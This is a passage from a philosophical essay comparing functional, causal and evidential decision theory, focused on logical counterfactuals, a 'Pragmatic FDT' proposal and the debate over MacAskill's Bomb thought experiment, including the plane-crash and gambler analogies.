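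The calculator objection therefore fails when the predictor runs a full simulation, but partial resemblance is a harder case. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a prisoner's dilemma against someone who was psychologically identical to him until the game began, and who defects. It seems that he should defect too, but then they are running the same algorithm, so he should cooperate. If he cooperates, though, they are running different algorithms, so he should defect after all. The puzzle depends on judging whether the algorithms are the same by what the players do. Yudkowsky and Soares instead compare the functions the players compute. If both players are deterministic and compute the same function on the same inputs, one can't defect while the other cooperates. If they are not deterministic, one mismatch in their actions doesn't show that their functions differ. This resolves the paradox, but it doesn't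 help with a twin who is merely similar.

### If the function had returned something else

Even if two computations match, FDT requires the agent to suppose that both returned something they did not. Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that there are no good models for supposing the impossible. Mathematicians suppose falsehoods, such as that there is a largest prime, in proofs by contradiction, but they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If F in fact returns "one box", then supposing that it returned "both" would imply that the opaque box was empty and also that it held a million.

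Schwarz has two further worries. First, an agent who makes such a supposition presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which contradicts the supposition, so her probabilities no longer obey the usual laws. Second, the supposition is about a function in general, not an event at a particular time, and it is unclear whether she may hold fixed what the function returns in other problems. If she may not, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

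MacAskill takes the supposition literally. He thinks that in the nearest world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, either mathematics is radically different or every mathematical claim is true. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so he imagines a world with no atoms or electrons and nothing of value in it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't want the agent to imagine such a world.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks no rule could settle what else an agent should imagine changing when she imagines her decision function returning a different output. He sees no possible fact that could settle whether his brother's function would have returned something different if his own had, and he thinks the same is true of any predictor whose algorithm isn't exactly his own. In his view, FDT therefore gives no answer in nearly every case.

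He considers an obvious repair, in which the agent asks what she would expect if she *learned* that her function returned "one box", which involves no impossibility. But this turns FDT into an updateless version of EDT. Suppose the predictor tests for a gene correlated with two-boxing. Learning that her function returned "one box" would be good news about the gene, so she would take one box, although FDT is supposed to recommend taking both. Counting only what she would learn about other algorithms doesn't help. An algorithm could check whether she had the lesion and, if so, damage her health and make her more likely to smoke. Refraining would then be good news about that algorithm's output, so the repaired theory would still recommend not smoking.

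Yudkowsky and Soares claim that CDT, like FDT, needs impossible suppositions, because a CDT agent imagines a different act while holding fixed what her decision function does. Schwarz replies that a causal theorist who supposes that the agent takes one box also supposes that her function returns "one box", and that most detailed versions of CDT require nothing impossible. Schwarz seems to be right, so the claim doesn't show that CDT shares this problem with FDT.

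FDT's defenders can reply, more modestly, that CDT also takes its causal structure as given and gives bad advice to an agent who is wrong about that structure. So a decision theory can be useful even if something else has to supply the dependencies. This shows that FDT's gap isn't fatal by itself, but FDT still has no counterpart to the experiments that reveal causal structure.

Demski points out that indeterminacy also affects other theories. EDT has serious problems when the agent is a computer program that can prove too much about what it will do. For simple cases he recommends UDT on a game tree, which doesn't involve logical counterfactuals. But whoever draws the tree has to decide whether the agent's choice and the predictor's calculation belong to the same information set, which is the same question as whether to draw an arrow from F to the forecast.

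Schwarz also suggests that the agent could suppose that she is *the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem*, which involves nothing impossible. If a predictor examined her, it is natural to say that it would have found a different disposition had she been a different kind of agent. She would still have been Scottish and had the same genes. So this supposition seems to give FDT's advice about simulators, nationality and lesions without any false mathematics. But it gives her no reason to cooperate with her psychological twin, because he would have reasoned as he does whatever kind of agent she was.

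### Pragmatic FDT

Pragmatic FDT is meant to keep FDT's central idea without a theory of logical counterfactuals. The agent goes through four steps:

1. She works out which act CDT recommends and its expected utility. This is her baseline.
2. She looks for likely matches between her own decision process and other processes in the world.
3. For each match, she finds the policy with the highest expected utility, assuming that the matching process follows whatever policy she adopts. She gives this assumption a probability, π. With probability 1 − π, the match is not real and the world takes no notice of her policy.
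4. If the best such policy beats the baseline, she adopts it. Otherwise she does what CDT recommends.

The agent uses ordinary methods to look for processes that match her decision procedure. A faithful copy needs hardly any checking. Two differently written programs can match if they always give the same answers, and two negotiators from the same culture might match only in how they respond to a low offer. If she can't see inside a process, she can try many inputs and look for one where its output differs from hers. If somebody claims to be a predictor, she can use randomized trials to test whether the predictor tracks her reasoning or relies on something superficial, such as a gene.

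She therefore takes both boxes against the nationality predictor and one box against a simulator. The proposal leaves MacAskill's sudden switches in place and adds another. An agent clever enough to tell whether she was inside the simulation would take one box there and both boxes in reality, and collect $1,001,000.

Pragmatic FDT is supposed to recommend taking both boxes in most cases against a perceptive human judge, because gut instinct tracks the agent's decision only loosely. This is hard to reconcile with step 3. Suppose the judge would be right 99 percent of the time if the match were real, and let π be the probability that it is. The expected gain from taking one box instead of both is then π × $979,000 − (1 − π) × $1,000, which is positive if π is above 1 in 980. Even a loose connection should therefore be enough to favor taking one box, because the prize is a thousand times the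 guaranteed amount.

Step 4 has a more serious flaw. Suppose the predictor is a simulator with an accuracy of 0.99, and the agent is sure of the match. If she expects to take one box, she is 99 percent confident that the million is there. CDT then values taking both boxes at $991,000. This baseline is higher than the $990,000 that the best policy is worth under the match, so she takes both. But if she expects to take both, the baseline is worth only $11,000, so she takes one. Under this rule, she should always do the opposite of what she expects to do, much like the man in Damascus under CDT. The proposal doesn't specify which expectation she should use. The easiest repair is to value the baseline act under the match as well, so that she compares $990,000 with $11,000, as an ordinary FDT agent would.

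Pragmatic FDT also doesn't avoid counterfactuals as completely as it is meant to. In step 3, the agent assumes that a finished simulation follows the policy she is only now adopting. Schwarz wanted an account of this kind of supposition. Pragmatic FDT instead stipulates what to suppose about the matching process and doesn't allow her to derive the contradictions that follow. This is enough for Newcomb's problem, and probably for most cases where a match is easy to establish, but it leaves the general question unanswered.

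The proposal rejects a match between her decision and a gene because we would need to see the gene change with her decision. But nobody has seen a finished simulation change that way either. Randomized trials are a better way to distinguish the two. Experimenters could offer half the participants, chosen at random before the predictor examines them, an extra $2,000 for taking one box. The offers would change a simulator's forecasts but not those of a predictor who tests for a gene. This would be good evidence that the simulator tracks how people reason, and so that an FDT agent should draw the arrow. But a causal theorist could accept the result and still take both boxes when there is no bonus, because the offers influenced both the forecasts and the choices, while the choices didn't influence the forecasts.

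## What should the agent do on seeing that the predictor has failed?

FDT's advice is hardest to accept when the agent can see that following it will kill her. MacAskill describes such a case, called Bomb, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left and Right. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her to predict which box she would take. It put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and otherwise left both boxes empty. Its error rate, ε, is 10⁻²⁴. The predictor left a note saying that it had predicted Right and so had put the bomb in Left.

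The agent is also the last person in the universe. She has a happy life, and she knows that she will never meet anyone else or face another choice that somebody has predicted. So she can't defend taking Left on the grounds that it would earn her a reputation or influence a later predictor.

An FDT agent's graph has an arrow from F, the output of her decision function, to the simulation. If F is "Left", the simulation almost certainly took Left too, so the predictor planted no bomb and she keeps her $100. If F is "Right", there is almost certainly a bomb and she pays the $100. So she takes Left, even though she sees the bomb. A CDT agent takes Right because she reasons that the bomb is there whatever she does. An EDT agent also takes Right, because once she has seen the bomb, she can't treat her taking Left as evidence that the box is empty.

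MacAskill finds FDT's recommendation much less plausible than the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT. According to *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog also considers it a decisive objection to FDT, and Schwarz calls it "insane".

The agent sees only that the predictor forecast Right, not that it failed. The forecast is wrong only if she takes Left, so the bomb is a sign of failure only to an agent who already expects to take Left. Suppose that half of all agents would take Left on seeing a bomb and half would take Right. Of those who see one, all but one in a trillion trillion take Right. An agent who hasn't made up her mind, and who thinks she is typical, should therefore infer from the bomb that she will take Right and pay the $100.

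### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill's objection relies on Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest payoff. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this principle, because an agent who already knows the outcomes doesn't need expected utility to compare them. In Bomb, the agent knows that she will die if she takes Left and lose $100 if she takes Right, so FDT violates the principle by recommending Left.

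MacAskill holds that an agent gives probability 1 to whatever is part of her evidence, such as the presence of a bomb. He adds that a similar principle could require only near-certainty, which would meet the objection that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. This seems right, because paying $100 would still look like the obvious choice if she thought there was one chance in a thousand that the bomb was a dud.

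FDT's defenders reject Guaranteed Payoffs. The principle requires an agent to take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem and to refuse to pay in Vaniver's bet, so anyone who disagrees about those cases has already given it up. Commenters on MacAskill's essay add that an agent who followed it couldn't make credible promises, and one suspects that applying it amounts to judging FDT by CDT's standards. That suspicion is a little unfair, since EDT gives the same answers in all these cases and most people find the principle obvious without having heard of either theory. Still, the principle can't persuade someone who would leave the thousand behind in the transparent Newcomb problem.

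Another commenter gives a counterexample that needs no predictor. Suppose a woman always refuses to say whether she has committed a crime. When she is innocent, she would do better to say so. But if she said so every time she was innocent, her silence at other times would amount to a confession. A defender of the principle can answer that her silence today protects her on later occasions, and that a full account of the payoffs would include this protection. MacAskill made the agent in Bomb the last person alive so that nobody could defend taking Left by pointing to later benefits.

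Demski would keep a version of the principle for problems in which the agent was certain of the outcome from the start. Bomb isn't one of them, because the predictor can err, so the agent can't be certain of the outcome until she sees the boxes.

### Comparing the policies in advance

Assume for now that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do *on seeing a bomb*, and that she takes Left whenever she finds it empty. Let L be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death. Before the forecast, the expected costs of her two policies are:

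Take Left on seeing a bomb: ε × L

Take Right on seeing a bomb: (1 − ε) × $100

Taking Left is the better policy if

L < $100 × (1 − ε) / ε.

At ε = 10⁻²⁴, the limit is about $10²⁶. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), by a forum writer called Heighn, argues that Left is the right choice. Heighn tells a critic in the comments that this would be so even if he valued his life at $10 trillion. That value is far below the limit, and it makes his expected loss from the risk of burning to death a billionth of a cent.

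Heighn concedes that an agent who valued her life infinitely should take Right. But to be consistent, she would also have to refuse to save money whenever doing so carried even a tiny risk of death, which nobody does.

The limit falls quickly as the predictor gets worse:

| Error rate | Left is the better policy if L is below |
|---|---|
| One in a trillion trillion | about $10²⁶ |
| One in a billion | about $100 billion |
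| One in a million | about $100 million |
| 1 percent | $9,900 |
| 10 percent | $900 |

At an error rate of 1 percent, then, an agent who reasons by policies pays the $100 to avoid anything worse than losing $9,900, which certainly includes burning. MacAskill's account of why FDT takes Left leaves out the chance of error. This makes no difference at an error rate of 10⁻²⁴, but it could wrongly suggest that FDT recommends Left against any decent predictor. At 1 percent, the agent pays because paying was already the better policy before she looked, not because she has seen the bomb.

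Some of FDT's defenders complain that the stakes distort our judgement. One commenter points out that most people would refuse to press a button that paid them $100 but had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. He suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine, in which case Left is the better policy if the error rate is below about 9 percent. This makes FDT's advice less shocking, but the horror of the bomb explains only part of our reaction. An agent who sees the fine in Left and chooses Left anyway pays $1,000 when she could have paid $100, and that still looks like a mistake.

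The comparison also depends on the predictor's error rate for agents who would take Left, but MacAskill gives a single figure for everyone. Suppose that one agent in a million would take Left, and that the predictor's failures all involve these agents. Its error rate for them is then 10⁻¹⁸, and the limit on L drops to $10²⁰. If the predictor's record includes no such agents, she can't tell from it how often the predictor would be wrong about her.

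Even a slight doubt about the stated figure lowers the limit sharply. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that somebody has misinformed her and the predictor is wrong 1 percent of the time. If she would take Left, her probability of finding a bomb is then about 10⁻¹¹, and the limit falls to $10 trillion, the amount Heighn supposed his life might be worth. With a doubt of one in a thousand, it falls to $10 million, and many people would value their lives at more than that.

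If she does find a bomb, her one-in-a-billion doubt about what she was told should become near certainty that she was misinformed, because misinformation is now about ten trillion times more likely than a genuine failure at the stated rate. Said Achmiz, who argued with Heighn in the comments, wrote that he would trust his eyes over what somebody had told him about a long-dead predictor. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* gives similar advice for real life, although it stipulates the agent's beliefs for the thought experiment. This gives a real person a good reason to take Right that doesn't require rejecting policy reasoning.

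### Has she learned which case she is in?

Suppose the agent has no such doubts. FDT's defenders say that MacAskill has picked the one case in a trillion trillion where the agent's policy goes wrong. Vaniver likens this to mocking passengers for boarding a plane that crashed. Heighn stresses that agents who take Left almost never see a bomb.

Achmiz thinks it no longer matters how improbable the predictor's failure was beforehand. The problem stipulates that the agent is facing a bomb, so the probability of that is now about 1, and the cases where Left is empty are ruled out. He would take Left if it were empty and Right if Left held a bomb. Heighn objected that a predictor could exploit this strategy by always forecasting Right, so that Achmiz had to pay every time. That is true, but the objection concerns how the strategy does on average, which Achmiz considers irrelevant once the agent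 has seen the bomb.

Achmiz and Heighn agree that an agent who would take Left sees a bomb with probability ε, and that she dies if she sees one and takes Left. They disagree about which of these facts should guide her. Her response to the bomb affects the value of her policy by determining both what happens after she sees one and the probability of seeing one, which is ε if she would take Left and 1 − ε if she would take Right. Achmiz treats that probability as fixed, because the bomb has already appeared. Heighn lets it vary with the agent's response, because the predictor based the forecast on that response.

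A CDT agent can accept that her response helped determine how often the bomb appears. But she will say that she can't affect the other occasions, and that her choice now only determines whether she lives or dies. An FDT agent replies that she is choosing for the other occasions too, because the function that produces her choice also produced the forecast. Both accept the same probabilities, so neither can use them to refute the other.

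Heighn sometimes makes a stronger claim, that the description of Bomb is contradictory. Left contains a bomb, but if the agent takes Left, the predictor foresaw this and planted none. He thinks we can resolve the contradiction either by holding the bomb fixed, in which case it is almost settled that she takes Right, or by letting her choice determine the prediction, in which case she should take Left. Achmiz answered, correctly, that there is no contradiction because the predictor isn't perfect. It is possible, though very rare, for an agent to see a bomb and take Left.

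Other commenters discussed a perfect predictor, which would make that situation impossible. One argued that by taking Left, the agent ensures that the bomb was never there. Achmiz then asked about an agent who is about to take Right when a cosmic ray strikes her brain and makes her take Left. She would burn, but this doesn't count against FDT. Its defenders think the forecast depends on the output of her function, which the cosmic ray doesn't change, rather than on the movement of her hand.

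Heighn also defends the odd advice to take Left in Bomb by saying that a decision theory should get an agent the most utility over her lifetime. This defence fits Bomb badly, because the agent will never face another predictor, and if she takes Left, nothing later in her life can make up for it. Her average utility does favour Left if it includes the lives she might have led if Left had been empty, but Achmiz thinks she should now ignore those cases.

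### How agents come to face the bomb

Demski tries to justify including those cases with his rule that a decision problem needs a construction, a definite way of putting agents into it. In Bomb, a predictor simulates an agent, forecasts its choice with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion, and then either plants a bomb or doesn't. If a trillion trillion agents who would take Left went through this procedure, we should expect one of them to see a bomb. Demski therefore thinks MacAskill has described one outcome of a larger problem, from the point of view of someone who already knows how it came out.

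If MacAskill had mentioned only a bomb in Left and a charge of $100 for Right, a UDT agent would take Right too. Demski's reading is fair, since MacAskill had no need to mention the error rate if only the bomb mattered. But knowing the procedure doesn't settle which agents to count. Taking Left loses ε × L on average across everyone the predictor examines, but it loses L across those who end up facing a bomb, for whom taking Right costs $100. Demski counts everyone because he judges policies by the prior. Someone who thinks an agent should act on what she has learned will count only the agents who have learned the same thing.

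Vladimir Nesov, who devised the counterfactual mugging, goes further and denies that the scene in Bomb has to be real. A policy includes responses to situations that may never occur. He gives the example of a computer procedure that takes a text and returns 0 or 1. Someone could prove by studying the code that it returns 0 for the text "green sky", even if nobody ever runs it on that text. Similarly, a predictor can work out what an agent would do on seeing a bomb, even if she never sees one. On Nesov's reading, MacAskill is asking what the agent's function returns for that observation. If it returns "Left", the scene he describes exists almost entirely in the predictor's imagination.

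Achmiz found this incoherent. He held that anything happening to him is real, even inside a simulation, and that a procedure nobody runs returns nothing. Nesov has the stronger argument about procedures, since 6288 + 1048 has a definite sum whether or not anyone adds the numbers. This explains how a predictor can forecast an agent's response to a bomb that isn't there, but not why an agent who experiences seeing a bomb should doubt that there is one. If the predictor had only proved a theorem about her, nobody would have that experience unless the bomb was real. She has a reason for doubt if the predictor created somebody who sees a bomb, and whether it did depends on how it ran the simulation.

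### What the simulation sees

MacAskill doesn't specify what the predictor showed the simulation. The predictor can't have shown it the real bomb, because the predictor had not yet decided whether to plant one. The simulation saw either an empty Left or a bomb that the predictor had made up. Wei Dai pointed out in the comments on MacAskill's essay that the right choice depends on which of these the simulation saw.

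An agent's policy has to cover both what she does on seeing a bomb and what she does on seeing Left empty. The expected costs of the four possible policies are:

| If she sees a bomb | If she sees Left empty | Cost if the simulation saw a bomb | Cost if the simulation saw Left empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | ε × L | ε × L |
| Right | Left | (1 − ε) × $100 | ε × $100 |
| Left | Right | ε × L + (1 − ε) × $100 | (1 − ε) × L + ε × $100 |
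| Right | Right | $100 | $100 |

If the simulation saw Left empty, the best policy is the one Achmiz favours, which is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. Before the prediction is made, the expected cost of this policy is 10⁻²² dollars. An agent who follows it and sees a bomb really has learned that the predictor failed, because it predicted that she would take Right if both boxes were empty, when she would have taken Left. This knowledge changes her choice to Right, which CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT all recommend.

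So FDT and UDT recommend Left only if the predictor forecast her response to a bomb. When a commenter raised a similar point about the note, Heighn disagreed because he thought her choice and the forecast would depend on the same function whether or not the simulation included the note. But FDT's formula selects an output for a particular observation, and a simulation given a different observation produces the output for a different input. The commenter compared this to two people pressing different buttons on the same type of calculator. The commenter was right, and on this reading Heighn's advice to take Left is a mistake even by FDT's standards.

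*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* removes the ambiguity by specifying that the predictor has forecast what the agent would do in exactly this situation, with a bomb in view. It also drops the note and the simulation, and replaces the $100 cost of Right with a glitter bomb inside it that will take the agent hours to clean up.

In *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do if she learned that there was a bomb and what she would do if she learned that there wasn't. Her best policy depends on how the predictor treats people like Achmiz, who would take Right only if there were a bomb. If it plants bombs only for agents who would take Right in both cases, Achmiz will almost always find Left empty, and he has no reason to change his policy. If it plants a bomb whenever either forecast is "Right", he will almost always find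 a bomb and have to pay, and taking Left in both cases is the better policy for any L below $10²⁶.

### What the note adds

The note raises the same difficulty, because the agent reads it before she chooses and might respond to it. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* argues that a predictor that only foresees what will actually happen couldn't leave an informative note. To predict her choice correctly, it would have to include the note in the simulation, so it would have to write the note before it knew whether to plant a bomb. To leave an informative note, the predictor must instead work out what she *would* do if she read that there was a bomb. It then leaves both the note and the bomb if she would take Right, and neither if she would take Left.

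On this reading, Bomb resembles a ransomware attack. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data, and the company can pay $100 to recover it or refuse and suffer a large loss. The extortionist also loses money if the company refuses, so he predicts how each company would respond and attacks only those he expects to pay. A company that would refuse is therefore almost always safe. Very rarely, he attacks one by mistake, and it refuses and loses its data.

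Refusing extortion seems much more reasonable here than taking Left does in Bomb, although the payoffs have the same structure. But a real company usually faces other extortionists, whom a refusal may discourage, while the agent in Bomb is the last person in the universe and has nobody to discourage. Deterrence probably explains some of the appeal of refusing, and it isn't part of FDT's case for taking Left.

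A reader of Heighn's 2025 defense of FDT, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, noticed that the note can conflict with the stated error rate. If an agent always does the opposite of what the note forecasts, any note that states what the predictor expects her to do after reading it will be wrong. The predictor therefore can't always leave an honest note and still be wrong only once in a trillion trillion times about every possible agent.

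The reader concluded that honest notes must be extremely rare. An agent then must plan for three observations: no note, a note forecasting Left, and a note forecasting Right. With two acts for each, she has eight policies to compare, but the reader thought MacAskill had applied FDT as if there were only two. If the predictor leaves notes at a low fixed rate, whatever its forecast, her best policy is to take Left when there is no note and Right when an honest note reports a bomb. Her response to such a rare note hardly affects how often she faces a bomb.

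We can avoid the conflict without making notes rare if the predictor bases its forecast on a fixed question, such as "What would she do on reading that I forecast Right?" The contrary agent would take Left on reading that note, so the predictor forecasts Left, plants no bomb and doesn't leave the note. The transparent Newcomb problem avoids paradox in the same way, and this approach restores the reading on which FDT takes Left.

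### If she may be the simulation

In his 2025 essay, Heighn denies that an FDT agent takes Left "in the full knowledge" that she will burn, as MacAskill claims. If the simulation sees everything she sees, she can't know whether she is real or simulated. Heighn compares her to a person who wakes up in one of two identical rooms, chosen by a coin toss, with no memory of what happened just before she fell asleep. If the coin landed heads, a box in front of her contains $10,000, and if it landed tails, it contains a $100 fine. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average. Asking whether she should take it if the coin landed tails is pointless, because she can't tell how it landed. Heighn thinks MacAskill's question about the bomb makes the same mistake.

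A reader replied with a case in which the predictor analyses the agent's brain without simulating her. FDT would still recommend Left, because the prediction would depend on her decision function. But she could not be a simulation, so she could know that the bomb was real. Heighn's answer to MacAskill therefore covers only some of the cases in which FDT takes Left.

Heighn adds that if she knew she was real, the forecast would no longer depend on the same function as her choice. That follows only if the simulation reasons differently. If the simulation is equally convinced, wrongly, that it is real, the forecast and her choice still depend on the same function, and she can still know what will happen if she takes Left.

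Where the predictor does run a conscious simulation, the agent has to work out how likely she is to be it. Suppose that there is one simulation, that it always sees a bomb, and that she gives equal weight to every instance that might be having her experience. If she would take Left, the simulation is certain to see a bomb and the original sees one with probability ε. Her credence that she is real is then

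ε / (1 + ε),

or about one in a trillion trillion. If she would take Right, the original sees a bomb with probability 1 − ε, and her credence that she is real is

(1 − ε) / (2 − ε),

or about ½. So how likely she is to be real depends on what she is going to do.

Suppose also that she follows CDT and cares about the original, whether she is the original or the simulation. Suppose too that the predictor's errors come from misreading the simulation's result, and that she expects the other instance to do whatever she expects to do herself.

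If she expects to take Left, she is almost sure that she is the simulation. Taking Right would then cause the predictor to plant a bomb, and the original would set it off. Her expected gain from taking Left instead of Right is

[(1 − 2ε) × L − ε × (L − $100)] / (1 + ε),

which is very nearly L, so she takes Left as she expected.

If she expects to take Right, she is about equally likely to be either instance. Taking Left would save the original $100 if she is the simulation and cost L − $100 if she is the original. Her expected gain from taking Left is about

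½ × $100 − ½ × (L − $100) = $100 − L/2,

which is negative if L is more than $200. So she takes Right, again as she expected.

Expecting to make either choice gives the agent a reason to make it, just as a CDT agent facing three simulations and a vote could settle on either act. Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply to her because she is unsure whether she is real, but that uncertainty doesn't determine which box she should take. She may also settle on the wrong one. If ε is 1 percent and L is $1 million, a policy of taking Left costs $10,000 on average, while taking Right costs $99. But a CDT agent who expects to take Left would calculate that she gains about $960,000 by doing so, and she would stick to it.

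An EDT agent doesn't have this problem, because she treats her choice as evidence of what the other instance does. She expects to lose about 2ε × L by taking Left and about $100 by taking Right, so at the original error rate she takes Left if L is below about $5 × 10²⁵, half the limit for policies. If she reasoned like those who answer 1/2 in the Sleeping Beauty problem, her limit would be the same as for policies. So EDT no longer recommends taking Right, as CDT originally did, once the agent may be a simulation who sees the bomb.

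All of this assumes that she cares about the original. An indexically selfish agent takes Right however unlikely she is to be real, because her choice matters to her only if she is the original, in which case Left kills her. Dai thinks that this version of MacAskill's argument succeeds against UDT as a theory for human beings, and that it may partly explain why taking Right seems so obvious.

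## What do comparisons with plane crashes and lost bets support?

FDT's defenders accept that an agent who takes Left in Bomb burns to death, but they deny that her death counts against the theory. Several explain why with a comparison. In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Vaniver likens using Bomb against FDT to calling people morons for boarding a plane that crashed. Vaniver argues that we should judge them by how uncertain they were when they decided to board.

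Heighn quoted the comment two years later in *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*. Just before the quotation, he grants that an agent who knows about the bomb could easily save her life for $100, and says this is the source of his disagreement with MacAskill. He answers that agents who take Left almost never see a bomb, quotes Vaniver, and moves on to MacAskill's next objection. He therefore needs the comparison to show why the rarity of the bomb means she should take Left when she does see one.

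### Judging a choice by how it turned out

The comparison relies on the principle that we should judge a choice by what the chooser knew, not by how it turned out. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) showed in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* how easily people break this principle. They gave students descriptions of other people's medical decisions and gambles. In one, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead with it. The man recovers in some versions and dies in others.

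The students had all the relevant information that the decision-makers had, but they still rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the decision turned out well. The students Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings, even though outcomes did affect them.

Some critics of FDT make the same mistake. One of Heighn's critics asks why FDT agents are dead if they are so rational. If he means only that the policy turned out badly once, Vaniver has a good answer, because a policy can be worth having even if we should expect it to lead to death in one of a trillion trillion cases. Another commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* says that someone who takes a gamble with a positive expected value and gets unlucky has acted rationally.

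MacAskill's own objection doesn't depend on hindsight. The physician had to decide before anyone could know whether the patient would live, whereas the agent in Bomb sees the bomb before she chooses. A comparable medical case would be a surgeon who has begun the operation, discovers that continuing will certainly kill the patient, and can still stop. Nobody would defend continuing on the grounds that 92 percent of patients survive. If we judge the agent by what she knew when she chose, as Vaniver recommends for the passengers, taking Left seems to have been a mistake.

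### Boarding the plane and taking the box

The passenger and the agent in Bomb differ in four ways:

| | Airline passenger | Agent in Bomb |
|---|---|---|
| When does she choose? | Before anything goes wrong | After the predictor has planted the bomb |
| What does she know then? | A crash is very unlikely | Taking Left will kill her |
| Can she still avoid the harm once she knows of it? | No | Yes, for $100 |
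| Does her disposition affect the risk? | No | Yes, a bomb is very unlikely if she would take Left and very likely if she would take Right |

The first three differences weaken the comparison. We excuse the passengers because they had no reason to expect a crash when they could still have stayed at home, and by the time they did, they had no choice. The last difference favours FDT. The agent's readiness to take Left makes it unlikely that she will ever face a bomb, whereas a passenger's character has no effect on the engines, so the comparison leaves out the main reason for taking Left.

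Achmiz described a version of Bomb that fits the comparison much better. The agent picks a box while both are closed and learns what was inside only afterward. Achmiz thinks it would be perfectly reasonable to take Left, at better odds than people accept whenever they cross the street. EDT and FDT also recommend Left. A CDT agent takes whichever box she expects to take, because she thinks a bomb is very unlikely if she expects to take Left and almost certain if she expects to take Right. If an agent takes the closed Left box and dies, we should judge her as we judge the passengers. If the boxes are open before she chooses, she no longer has the uncertainty that excused her.

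Vaniver could answer that boarding the plane corresponds to *having* the policy of taking Left. The comparison then defends the policy well, since the benefit outweighs a tiny risk in both cases. But nothing the passengers do corresponds to taking Left after seeing the bomb, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent should carry out the policy.

Vaniver argues for that separately, by counting how the agent's decision affects hypothetical versions of herself, including those who find Left empty. The plane crash comparison can't help justify counting these effects, because the passengers' decision to board affects only what happens on their own flight.

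### The gambler who has lost

Demski says MacAskill's objection is like criticizing a gambling strategy because it sometimes loses. He imagines a gambler who has just lost a bet that was a trillion trillion to one in her favour and complains that the bet no longer looks rational. He thinks an agent who complains about FDT on finding the bomb is in the same position.

Like the passenger, the gambler made her choice before anything went wrong. She has already lost and can only complain, whereas the agent in Bomb hasn't lost anything yet and won't lose more than $100 unless she takes Left. Vaniver's coin bet is closer to Bomb than Demski's gamble is, because the loser of the coin bet can still back out.

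Demski supports his comparison by describing how to treat Bomb as a gamble. He uses the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which each act has an outcome in each possible state of the world, and the probabilities of the states don't depend on the act. Demski says there are only two ways to fit Bomb into this framework. We can leave out the predictor, in which case the agent simply chooses between a bomb and no bomb. Or we can start from the prior, and then the framework recommends Left. The second approach gives this table, if we assume again that the agent takes Left whenever she finds it empty:

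| | Predictor is right (probability 1 − ε) | Predictor is wrong (probability ε) |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left on seeing a bomb | Pays nothing | Burns to death |
| Take Right on seeing a bomb | Pays $100 | Pays nothing |

At MacAskill's error rate, the top row is clearly the better gamble. But once the agent sees the bomb, she knows that the predictor forecast Right, which rules out both outcomes where she pays nothing. If she takes Right, the predictor was correct and she pays $100, and if she takes Left, the predictor was wrong and she burns. These outcomes are in different columns, so her choice now determines whether the predictor was correct, whereas nothing an ordinary gambler does after the dice land can change what they show.

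A causal theorist will therefore reject the table, just as she refuses to divide Newcomb's problem into the states "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". She thinks taking Left now means choosing the right-hand column, whereas Demski thinks it means choosing the top row, with the column probabilities still at 1 − ε and ε. The gambler comparison supports Left only if Demski is right, and it gives a causal theorist no reason to agree with him.

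### A lottery ticket and a $100 button

In 2026, a reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay against FDT proposed a parody called "Lottery Decision Theory". A ticket costs $100 and has a one in a trillion trillion chance of winning $1 million. You don't know it, but this is the one time you would win. The reader suggests that if a single unlikely case could refute FDT, this one could prove that you should play the lottery. But buying the ticket would be a mistake, because the expected winnings are only 10⁻¹⁸ dollars.

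The parody depends on the buyer not knowing that she will win. Another reader pointed out that the agent in Bomb can see the bomb, and that someone who knew her ticket would win should buy it. FDT and UDT agree, because the best policy, judged by the prior, is to buy a ticket only if you know it will win. Nobody has fixed the draw by forecasting how you would respond to that knowledge. In Bomb, the predictor has made such a forecast and acted on it, and FDT's case for taking Left depends on that forecast.

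The same reader thinks we shouldn't judge decision theories by cases that nobody would encounter in a million lifetimes. Bomb is that rare. Vaniver has compared a trillion trillion seconds with the age of the universe. If an agent who would take Left had faced the predictor once a second since the Big Bang, the chance that she would ever have seen a bomb would be about one in 2.3 million.

Bentham's Bulldog replied to the reader that a theory can turn out badly for someone without being wrong, but that a single wrong answer about what to do refutes it, however rare the case. This seems right if a decision theory is supposed to cover every case. Somebody choosing a rule to live by could reasonably give Bomb almost no weight, but she might still want to know what to do if she saw the bomb. Bentham's Bulldog still has to show that Left is the wrong answer, and for that he relies on the principle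 MacAskill uses, which FDT's defenders reject.

A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* tries to explain why Left seems wrong by imagining a button that pays $100 but carries a one in a trillion trillion risk of burning to death. The commenter thinks most people would refuse to press it because of a bias about tiny chances of terrible outcomes, and that Bomb exploits the same bias. Refusing is indeed hard to defend, because the risk costs someone who values her life at $10 million only 10⁻¹⁷ dollars.

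But somebody with this bias should also refuse to take Left when the boxes are closed. Achmiz thinks taking Left is reasonable then, and objects only when the agent can see the bomb and the chance of burning is no longer tiny. So the bias can't explain his objection, though it may explain other people's. The button would be more like Bomb if a warning light came on whenever the next press would be fatal, and refusing to press it then would not be a bias.

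### A passenger with a parachute

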